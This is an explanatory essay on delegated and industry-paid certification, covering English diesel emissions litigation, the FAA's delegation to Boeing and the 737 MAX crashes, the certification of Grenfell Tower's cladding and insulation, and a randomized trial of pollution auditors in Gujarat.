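In the largest recent case, about 1.6 million people have brought claims in England over diesel emissions from other makers' vehicles. In July 2026 the High Court ruled on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. It held that a device is illegal only if its purpose is to make the emissions controls work better when it senses a test, according to the court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The claimants could not win merely by showing that the controls worked less well outside test conditions. The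 judge rejected most of the allegations. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, counts three vehicles with prohibited devices, one from Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën.

The claimants' lawyers say that courts elsewhere in Europe read the law more broadly. The judge accepted that a broader reading would have produced more findings against the makers, including at least one against each of the lead manufacturers. Under her reading, independent road tests like West Virginia's can reveal excess emissions, but claimants in an English court also need evidence of what the engineers intended. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported that the judge refused permission to appeal in October 2026, so the claimants would have to apply directly to the Court of Appeal.

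## Aircraft: manufacturers' employees acting for the regulator

American carmakers run their own emissions tests and send the results to the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives American aircraft makers a larger role by letting some of their employees decide on its behalf whether their employer's design meets the law. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this authority around the time of the 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes in less than five months, killing 346 people.

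### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules. The maker must show that the design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. A maker that modifies an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate. Boeing received one for the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, half a century after the FAA certified the original 737. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, the last step before delivery.

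For more than 50 years, federal law has allowed the FAA to delegate its findings to qualified private individuals. Regulators in other countries also delegate, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which presents the results of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. That figure counts all activities equally, so it doesn't show whether the FAA had kept the new and safety-critical work.

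### From appointed individuals to company-run units

Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers, called designees, to make findings for it. Many worked for the manufacturer, but each had an FAA contact who oversaw their work. One engineer who had served under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the older designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer exists.

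The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorised a company to set up a unit of its own employees to do the FAA's work. An experienced company such as Boeing could appoint the unit's members with little FAA involvement. Boeing also managed its unit's members, and their questions to the FAA usually went through Boeing managers and advisers. The FAA wanted its engineers to spend less time on routine enquiries, but an international panel that reviewed the MAX found that going through these intermediaries prevented the unit's members from raising concerns freely.

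Boeing therefore chose, paid and supervised the people who judged its designs. Under ISO/IEC 17000 the designees' work would be first-party, even though they acted in the FAA's name. The older system had weaknesses too. In one case the FAA took more than three years to stop renewing a designee after it became concerned about his work.

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 designees, and only six of the engineers were senior. They also did certification work themselves. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2015 that FAA oversight of such units often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

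### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and placed them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

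The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A false reading from that sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had brought it back up. Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, but most did not know that the system existed.

On 28 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches that stop it. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention the switches. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed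 after six minutes and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Both airlines were also accused of poor maintenance. But sensors fail, and a design in which one false reading can lead to a crash leaves little margin for mistakes by mechanics or pilots.

### What the FAA delegated

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated them too. Insurance Journal (2020), citing the inspector general's timeline, reported that the FAA handed final approval of MCAS back to Boeing late in the process.

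Boeing's managers approved a redesign in March 2016 that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to agree to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and neither did the FAA office that had delegated the work on MCAS, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans. FAA test pilots knew, because the redesign affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. Delegation made it easier for the FAA to miss the change, but poor communication inside the agency also contributed.

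The FAA also relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes to an aircraft were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS as one of them (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*). The minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact".

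The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found five cases in which Boeing's designees knew of a problem or a relevant decision but apparently did not tell the FAA.

| Date | What designees knew or asked | Outcome at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system | A designee agreed |
| 2015 | A designee asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Colleagues largely dismissed the concern |
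| 2016 | A designee asked whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activation | Boeing found no breach of requirements and made minor adjustments |
| 2015–18 | Several designees knew that a test pilot had taken over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond in time |
| 2017 | A designee knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering them |

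Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. The test pilot's result cast doubt on this central safety assumption, but no rule specifically required designees to report it. The committee acknowledges that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules.

The designees' questions support part of the argument for delegation. Boeing's engineers had identified the reliance on one sensor and the danger of repeated activation years before the crashes, and a small outside team might have missed both. Unlike PIP's certifier, which lacked evidence that others held, Boeing's designees had the evidence. But they had no duty to pass it on, and they worked under managers who had reasons to keep costs down and the programme on schedule.

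The House committee called the FAA's failure regulatory capture. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that it had led the FAA to significantly misunderstand MCAS. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that designees were independent. The committee's and inspector general's findings are compatible, but the inspector general's are more useful for reform because they show that stricter compliance with the existing rules would not have been enough.

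### Pressure on Boeing's designees

In November 2016, as the MAX neared certification, Boeing surveyed its designees about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave Congress the results. Of the more than 520 respondents, 39% said they had faced undue pressure, and 80% of those had faced it in more than one situation. Among all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House report describes the 39% both as having "experienced" undue pressure and as having perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. Respondents' comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their work for Boeing and for the FAA, so some may have been describing ordinary strain at work. Only about a third of the designees answered, and those who felt pressured may have been more eager to reply, or more afraid to. Even if nobody else felt pressure, the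 39% amounts to about 200 people, or 14% of all designees.

Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure, though employees can understand the process and still be afraid to use it.

The double role could give engineers conflicting duties. A Senate Commerce Committee document describes an engineer who had to test engines for the FAA while preparing the same engines to pass.

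None of this proves that pressure on designees caused the flaw in MCAS. The inspector general found evidence of undue pressure at Boeing while the MAX was being certified, but Insurance Journal reported that none of it related directly to work on that aircraft. There is much stronger evidence that the FAA lacked important information than that pressure caused the flaw.

The FAA had earlier warnings about Boeing's unit. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million for a series of production and compliance failures, and up to $24 million more if it did not improve. The FAA had found that some staff who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead, so the settlement barred the unit's two most senior managers from advocating for the company. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion, so a penalty of this size was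 unlikely to affect its decisions much.

FAA employees also reported pressure from industry. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff in the FAA's wider safety organisation responded, so the percentage may not be representative. But the House committee documented cases of FAA managers overruling their own specialists and siding with Boeing, including on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Moving decisions from Boeing to the FAA would therefore reduce one conflict of interest but would not free them from Boeing's influence.

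### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The maker still selects new members of its unit, but the FAA must approve each one. Members may speak directly to FAA staff. Supervisors at makers of large airliners face civil penalties if they interfere with a member's work for the FAA. The law also requires these makers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command, as MCAS did.

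The law also restricts what the FAA can delegate. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA must review and verify a maker's assumptions about human behavior before delegating tasks that involve safety-critical design features. This addresses the MAX's main problem more directly than the ban on interference does, because a designee under no pressure can still accept a bad assumption about pilots.

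FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a policy the agency issued in September 2022 to protect designees from interference by their employers. But Boeing still pays its designees and controls their careers.

### What changed at Boeing

The 2020 law also set up the ODA Expert Review Panel, whose members included people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and manufacturers with delegated authority. The panel used seven surveys and more than 250 interviews, and in February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

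The expert panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, which left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it used to decide whom to furlough, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The Air Current reported that interviewees also gave the panel examples of "unintended consequences" after designees raised concerns.

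The panel criticised Boeing for giving too little attention to human factors, the study of how people use and misuse equipment, and for seeking too little input from pilots. The FAA announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for the Design* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing.

Two months after the panel reported, the engineers' union SPEEA (2024) alleged that Boeing managers had retaliated against two designees who insisted that the company re-examine earlier work on the 777 and 787 in light of new FAA advice. One designee left the company, and the union filed a labour complaint to obtain Boeing's report to the FAA about the incident. The allegation does not establish what happened, but the dispute shows how hard it can be for a designee to challenge Boeing's account without seeing it.

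Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that a later survey, which Boeing commissioned from an outside firm, found that 24.1% of Boeing's designees expressed some concern and suggested that pressure was easing. The fall from 39% is encouraging, but it may partly reflect different questions or respondents. Production staff remained under pressure. In a May 2024 survey obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% of Boeing respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards.

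### What the FAA took back and returned

The FAA has withdrawn some of Boeing's authority since the crashes, but never the whole of it.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stops Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2020 | Keeps all compliance findings for the MAX's redesign |
| 2022 | Stops Boeing from issuing certificates for the 787; renews Boeing's general authorisation for three years |
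| May 2025 | Renews the general authorisation for another three years |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft |

In 2022, Boeing asked for a five-year renewal, according to Air Freight News. For the 2025 renewal, the FAA looked at whether Boeing had banned interference with designees, and whether the unit could audit itself and complete projects independently. The FAA said it "saw improvements in most areas", according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025).

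According to the Senate Commerce Committee, FAA oversight officials began a request as early as August 2023 to let Boeing issue the certificates again, although inspectors were finding more issues per inspection. Five months later, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight. The FAA then limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. By summer 2026 it had raised the limit to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

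The alternating weeks that began in September 2025 let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors with its own. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have recorded fewer problems, but FAA (2026) reports comparable findings over eight months. However, Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing results and that the company's authority depended on them. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits, but occasionally taking back a week without notice would better test whether Boeing's inspectors remain as strict.

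The certificates also have little to do with the MCAS failure. An inspector who issues an airworthiness certificate checks that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS was part of the approved design, so FAA inspectors could have examined every MAX before delivery and still approved both aircraft that crashed. The 2020 law's limits on delegating design work are more relevant to preventing a similar failure than the dispute over who signs these certificates.

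### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation point to aviation's safety record, which has also inspired calls for an aviation-style regulator for AI. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. In 2019 its acting head cited one passenger death in 90 million flights over ten years.

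This record shows that extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence about ODA, which the FAA fully introduced only about halfway through those 20 years. Many aircraft in service had received their original approval under the older system, and better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also reduced accidents. The figures covered only American airlines, so they excluded both MAX crashes, even though an American company had designed the aircraft and the FAA had approved it.

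The House committee noted that Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under ODA, and that regulators grounded both, the 787 in 2013 after battery fires. Two models from one company are too few to condemn the whole system, and the committee did not investigate other manufacturers' ODA units. But the two groundings are better evidence of how delegation worked at Boeing than the number of safe flights in the United States.

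Defenders also argue that the FAA lacks the staff and knowledge to do the work itself. This is true in the short term. If each of Boeing's 1,500 designees spent only a tenth of their time on FAA work, replacing them would take 150 full-time specialists, six times the number of engineers in the FAA's Boeing office. Many would also have to learn systems that Boeing's engineers had spent years designing.

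However, the FAA's lack of knowledge is partly a result of delegation. The international panel warned that FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had not been involved enough in the work. Engineers who rarely review flight-control systems become worse at judging them, which gives the FAA another reason to delegate the next review. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that audits months or years later were unlikely to find unsafe designs.

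The FAA could make the compliance findings itself for any new system that can override a pilot, and leave routine work to designees. It kept those findings for itself when Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes, as HSToday reported, and it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. It would still have to resist Boeing's influence. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

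## Grenfell Tower: testing and certifying cladding and insulation

The FAA never learned some of what Boeing's designees knew about the 737 MAX. British certifiers of building materials could also miss what manufacturers knew, because manufacturers commissioned the fire tests and could choose which results to hand over. On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in one flat spread over the whole of Grenfell Tower, a high-rise block in west London, and killed 72 people. It was the country's worst residential fire since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024).

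A refurbishment had recently covered the tower in aluminium panels with a plastic core, made by Arconic. The public inquiry into the fire found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast, and that the foam insulation behind them contributed. Most of the insulation was Celotex RS5000, and about 5% was Kingspan K15. All three products had certificates from outside bodies. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) uses internal emails and witnesses' evidence to trace how the makers obtained these certificates. Its findings are not criminal verdicts. Claude Wehrle, the Arconic manager most closely involved, declined to appear, citing French law.

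### What the fire tests could show

Government guidance called Approved Document B offered two main ways to insulate the outer walls of a building over 18 metres tall. Builders could use insulation "of limited combustibility", which ruled out foams such as K15 and RS5000. Or they could have a laboratory build the complete wall on a large rig, set a fire against it and measure the temperature higher up. This test is called BS 8414, and its pass criteria are in a document called BR 135. A pass applied only to the exact combination of materials on the rig, so no insulation board could pass by itself.

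The guidance allowed outer panels with either a British rating, Class 0, or a European one, Class B. The two ratings came from different tests, and a panel with one would not necessarily qualify for the other.

### Arconic's undisclosed result

Arconic's panel, Reynobond 55 PE, was a 3 mm sheet of polyethylene between two thin aluminium skins. Fabricators either riveted it flat to a frame or folded it into a tray-like "cassette" that hung on hidden rails. The panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. In December 2004 the French laboratory CSTB tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panel achieved Class B, but CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing more than 400 kW of heat.

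Arconic said it had considered the cassette result a fluke, but it did not test cassettes again until 2011. CSTB had to stop that test early too, and the cassettes were rated Class E. The riveted result was also doubtful. Wehrle later wrote that Arconic had got its Class B rating by "arranging" the system to pass, though the inquiry could not establish how.

To sell the panel in Britain, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier that designers trusted. Its contract with the BBA required it to supply all its test data and report anything new. Arconic supplied the test result for the riveted panels but withheld the one for the cassettes. In 2010 Wehrle told colleagues to keep the cassettes' failure to meet Class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". In 2011 he told a Spanish customer that the cassettes were Class E, but did not tell the BBA. In February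 2014 he told sales staff that every version of the panel was now Class E. Less than three months later, Arconic's British sales representative sent the old BBA certificate, without comment, to the firm installing Grenfell's cladding.

### How the BBA wrote and renewed the certificate

The BBA had been deceived, but it also made serious mistakes. CSTB had limited its Class B rating to riveted panels, but the BBA's project manager accepted it for both forms of the panel. At Arconic's suggestion, the BBA certified the panel as it left the factory, although nobody would install it on a building in that state. It also wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", but the British test reports Arconic had supplied were for a fire-retardant version. According to the inquiry, nobody at the BBA was an expert in how materials react to fire.

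The BBA reviewed its certificates every three years. In the review that began in October 2013, its staff wrote to Arconic at least twelve times without getting the information they needed. The BBA could have suspended the certificate, but in January 2015 it decided to finish the review using Arconic's website, datasheets and brochures. Managers had a backlog of reviews, and one said it was common to close them without the maker's information.

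A contractual right to every test result is of little use to a certifier that doesn't know which tests exist. CSTB knew about the tests because it had run them. The BBA had arranged for CSTB to report problems at Arconic's factory, but had not asked it for fire tests. By December 2014 CSTB's website also listed the panel's poorer European ratings, but the BBA did not consider searching laboratories' websites part of a review.

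In August 2017, after the fire, the BBA reissued the certificate with the standard panel still wrongly in Class B. Wehrle had commented on a draft without pointing out the error. A BBC journalist gave the BBA the later test reports in February 2018. That November, the BBA learned of the 2004 cassette test from an expert's report to the inquiry, and then suspended the certificate.

### Kingspan's test of an earlier product

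In May 2005 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a privatised government laboratory, tested a wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation. Kingspan had chosen non-combustible outer boards that nobody would install on a real building. The wall passed, and Kingspan began to advertise K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general.

Kingspan then changed K15's chemistry and added small holes to its foil facing, and by September 2006 it was selling the new version. The foil supplier had warned that gases from the burning foam could escape through the holes and catch fire. Between December 2007 and June 2008, four walls containing the new K15 failed the test. Ivor Meredith, who managed Kingspan's testing, described the first failure to his managers as a "raging inferno". Kingspan continued to sell the new K15 on the basis of the 2005 test.

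Kingspan did not tell the BBA about the failures or that the 2005 test had used the old version. In its first K15 certificate, in October 2008, the BBA copied Kingspan's description of the test, including a claim that the product itself met BR 135. The BBA also advised anyone planning a building over 18 metres to consult Kingspan itself, which almost always recommended K15. When the BBA proposed clearer wording two months later, Kingspan's technical manager, Philip Heath, told colleagues to "let the file gather dust". The amended certificate probably did not appear until July 2013.

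In July 2014 another wall passed at BRE, this time with a trial version of K15 that Kingspan never sold. There was evidence that Meredith had arranged for the "trial" labels to be removed before the boards reached BRE. Kingspan used the result to promote ordinary K15 and withdrew the result only in October 2020. BRE could have prevented the substitution by buying the boards from a builders' merchant, just as regulators test cars borrowed from private owners.

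### Celotex's altered test rig

Celotex wanted to compete with Kingspan's K15 and could not understand how Kingspan had got a foam board accepted for tall buildings. It responded by renaming an existing product RS5000. A wall containing RS5000 failed a test at BRE in February 2014. For a second test in May, Celotex used thicker outer panels and added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn. It put the boards beside the upper temperature sensors and at the top of the rig, where the wall was most likely to fail. It covered them with thinner panels to keep the surface even, and the wall passed.

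Celotex did little to hide the boards from BRE. The thinner panels showed as a red band across the rig, which stood in the laboratory for 17 days after the test. But Phil Clark, the BRE employee in charge, left both the boards and the thinner panels out of his report. He told the inquiry that he had not known about the boards. The inquiry did not believe him, because he had signed for the thinner panels, his head camera had recorded remarks that made little sense unless he knew about the boards, and the contractor who built the rig said BRE knew what was on it.

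Celotex asked BRE to remove a photograph that showed the boards. BRE kept it, but two colleagues who checked the report failed to notice that the photograph did not match the list of materials. BRE's procedures required staff to compare the rig with its drawings, and BRE had forms for checking the components, but Clark said staff did not normally use them.

Celotex warned customers in its small print that the result applied only to the wall it described. Because of the omission, even a builder who copied that description exactly would have built a wall that nobody had tested. Celotex also prepared a shortened report for customers, with no photographs.

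### Commercial pressure without a bribe

The inquiry found no evidence that Clark gained personally from helping Celotex. It concluded that BRE had gradually grown too close to its clients and had sacrificed rigour and independence "in favour of financial sustainability". The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* (2024) presents this as a failure of the privatised laboratory. The BRE case resembles the future-fees problem in the illustrative calculation, except that an employee can come to see helping customers as part of the job without calculating how much an honest report would cost the laboratory in future fees.

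BRE did not always give way. When flames rose over the top of another Kingspan wall in a March 2014 test, BRE refused to classify the wall as a pass, even after Kingspan complained and said it was consulting lawyers. But BRE still issued a report describing the test. Consultants later relied on that report in many "desktop assessments", written opinions that an untested wall would pass.

### Building control and the spread of bad certificates

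Local Authority Building Control (LABC) represents the council departments that check whether buildings meet the regulations. It also certified products, partly to bring in business for its members. Councils were supposed to accept LABC certificates without repeating the assessment, so a mistake in one certificate could affect buildings across England and Wales.

In May 2009 LABC certified that Kingspan's K15 insulation could "be considered a material of limited combustibility", which was false. According to the inquiry, Kingspan had given LABC no fire test data. Philip Heath of Kingspan then stopped further fire tests on K15 and planned to rely on the certificate "until we are challenged".

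LABC drafted its approval of RS5000 before it had seen BRE's classification report, and copied wording from a Celotex email, including a typing error. When the report arrived, the assessor asked whether the certificate should cover only the wall BRE had tested. In August 2014, LABC still issued a certificate that implied general approval for tall buildings.

The National House Building Council (NHBC) insures new homes and, through a subsidiary, is the largest private provider of building control. It did not work on the Grenfell refurbishment. By 2013 its specialists knew that K15 was combustible and that Kingspan had only one successful wall test, but NHBC continued to accept K15 on tall buildings. A manager eventually admitted that customers' likely reaction had influenced the decision. John Lewis, a specialist surveyor, said NHBC had also questioned the point of rejecting K15 if council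 inspectors would probably approve it. Competition between inspectors can therefore lower standards even when an inspector knows a product should be rejected.

NHBC was much stricter with Celotex. In June 2014 its staff suspected that Celotex had over-engineered the test rig, although they did not know about the added boards. NHBC later rejected the use of RS5000 on a tall building in London. Its doubts show that a sceptical reader could find problems in a BRE report without having evidence of fraud.

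### Deception and accommodation

The makers deceived each of these four bodies at some point, but each also made it easier for them to sell dangerous products.

| Body | What makers hid from it | Its own contribution |
|---|---|---|
| BBA | Arconic's cassette results; Kingspan's changed formula and failed tests | Accepted makers' wording and renewed a certificate without the data it had requested |
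| BRE | Kingspan's use of a trial product in July 2014 | Left Celotex's added boards out of its report |
| LABC | Celotex's added boards | Certified K15 without fire test data and treated a wall test as approval of a product |
| NHBC | Celotex's first failed test and added boards | Accepted K15 on tall buildings despite knowing it was combustible |

A public register of every fire test, including failures, would have made it much harder for Arconic to hide the cassette result, but it would not have helped LABC, whose staff misunderstood what the tests meant. The inquiry attributed the BBA's and LABC's failures over K15 to "serious incompetence" and said both had compromised their independence by negotiating the wording of certificates with Kingspan. These two faults reinforced each other, because a certifier without its own fire expert has little basis for refusing a client's wording.

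### Why the accreditor did not catch the failures

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was responsible for checking the BBA and BRE. The inquiry judged UKAS "too lenient" with the BBA, according to *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report learnings for the TIC sector* (2024), a summary by BMTA, a trade association for testing laboratories. UKAS had a policy of watching BRE carry out a live test every four years but did not follow it. Long-standing flaws in its assessments of both bodies continued after the fire.

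BRE's written procedures included the checks that would have exposed the altered rig, so an accreditor that read only the procedures could have been satisfied. An assessor visiting every four years would probably have missed the Celotex test itself, but could have opened a few finished test files, looked for the component checklists and compared photographs with lists of materials. At the BBA, staff records would have shown the lack of fire expertise, and the Arconic file would have shown that it had spent more than a year asking for information it never received. These were weaknesses in competence and procedure, which accreditation under the ISO standards is supposed to examine.

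UKAS's leniency also mattered to building inspectors, who never dealt with it. The inquiry accepted that, under the government's guidance, they could ordinarily rely on certificates from accredited bodies, but not when a certificate was ambiguous or obviously wrong.

### What the organisations said

Arconic's French subsidiary, which made the panels, rejects the main findings against it. In a statement published in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, it denies selling an unsafe product or misleading any certifier, and says all its test reports were publicly available. But CSTB published only summaries, kept the full reports confidential to the customer, and probably did not list the European ratings until late 2014. The subsidiary's president, Claude Schmidt, agreed at the hearings that nobody would have known about the failed cassette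 test without the fire, but he denied that it was a "deadly secret", according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*, and said the panel was not dangerous in itself.

Celotex said in September 2024 that it was considering the report carefully. At the hearings, Kingspan defended claiming Class 0 for K15 after testing only the foil facing, arguing that this was a literal reading of the guidance. The BBA argued that anyone who read the whole Arconic certificate carefully would have seen that it had no British test results for the standard panel, though its witness conceded that the wording was "poor". BRE's witnesses denied giving Kingspan the advice and unofficial comments that Meredith had recorded at the time. LABC's scheme manager accepted that its RS5000 certificate could have been much clearer.

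In May 2024 police were investigating 19 organisations and 58 individuals and expected no charges before late 2026, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report*.

### Who should certify building products

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, as CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report* notes. It would assess products and issue certificates itself, which The Construction Index interprets as replacing private certification with state certification. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator each product's full testing history, and certificates would include the supporting test results.

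In its February 2025 response, the government accepted the recommendation for a single regulator but rejected giving it the job of testing and certifying products, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. Private bodies would continue to do that work under stronger public oversight. A consultation paper published at the same time proposed extending safety rules to the many construction products that had none. In January 2026, as a step towards the single regulator, the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees work on tall residential buildings, moved from the Health and Safety Executive to a separate public body.

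The government's objection has some merit, because an agency that certifies a panel may be reluctant to admit later that the panel is dangerous. EU car law deals with that problem by separating the officials who approve cars from those who check them on the road, and a construction regulator could do the same. Keeping private certifiers avoids that conflict of interest for the regulator, but as long as makers choose and pay the certifiers, the conflict that affected BRE and the BBA remains. How well a public regulator can counter that conflict will depend on whether it can see failed tests, inspect testers' files without notice and stop a bad tester from working.

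## The Gujarat experiment and other measurements of tester bias

The Grenfell inquiry had access to the certifiers' emails because it was investigating a fire. Such investigations explain how testers failed in cases that ended badly, but they cannot show how often testers favour their clients in other cases. Measuring that requires repeating many ordinary tests and comparing the results. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they also changed who chose and paid the testers at about half of the industrial plants in a trial.

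### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by one of the experiment's funders. In response, the state's High Court required the plants most likely to pollute to have an outside audit every year. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

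The court had added safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. This was stricter than the EU's rule for medical devices, which requires a change of lead auditor but not of firm. The board could also strike off an auditor for a false report.

Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, and a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

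Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board made little use of the reports. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a teaching case (Pande 2016).

### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

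- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant from a central pool, whatever they reported. The money came from funds raised for the study.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
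- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the back-check reading, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They averaged these differences separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then combined the two averages:

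score = ½ × (average water difference + average air difference)

A score of zero means the auditor matched the back-checks on average, and a negative score means they understated pollution. High and low errors partly cancel out, so ordinary measurement error affects the score less than a consistent bias towards the client does. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

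Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors, and they kept the results from the board. They could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerned particulates, the fine dust and droplets in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

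Auditors also put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks put only 19% there. If the auditors' cluster had come from plants saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the back-checks would have found it too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently overstated the pollution of clean plants, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

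| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The last row shows the gap between the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit and the share that back-checks found to be within it. The new system reduced this gap by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than the back-checks did.

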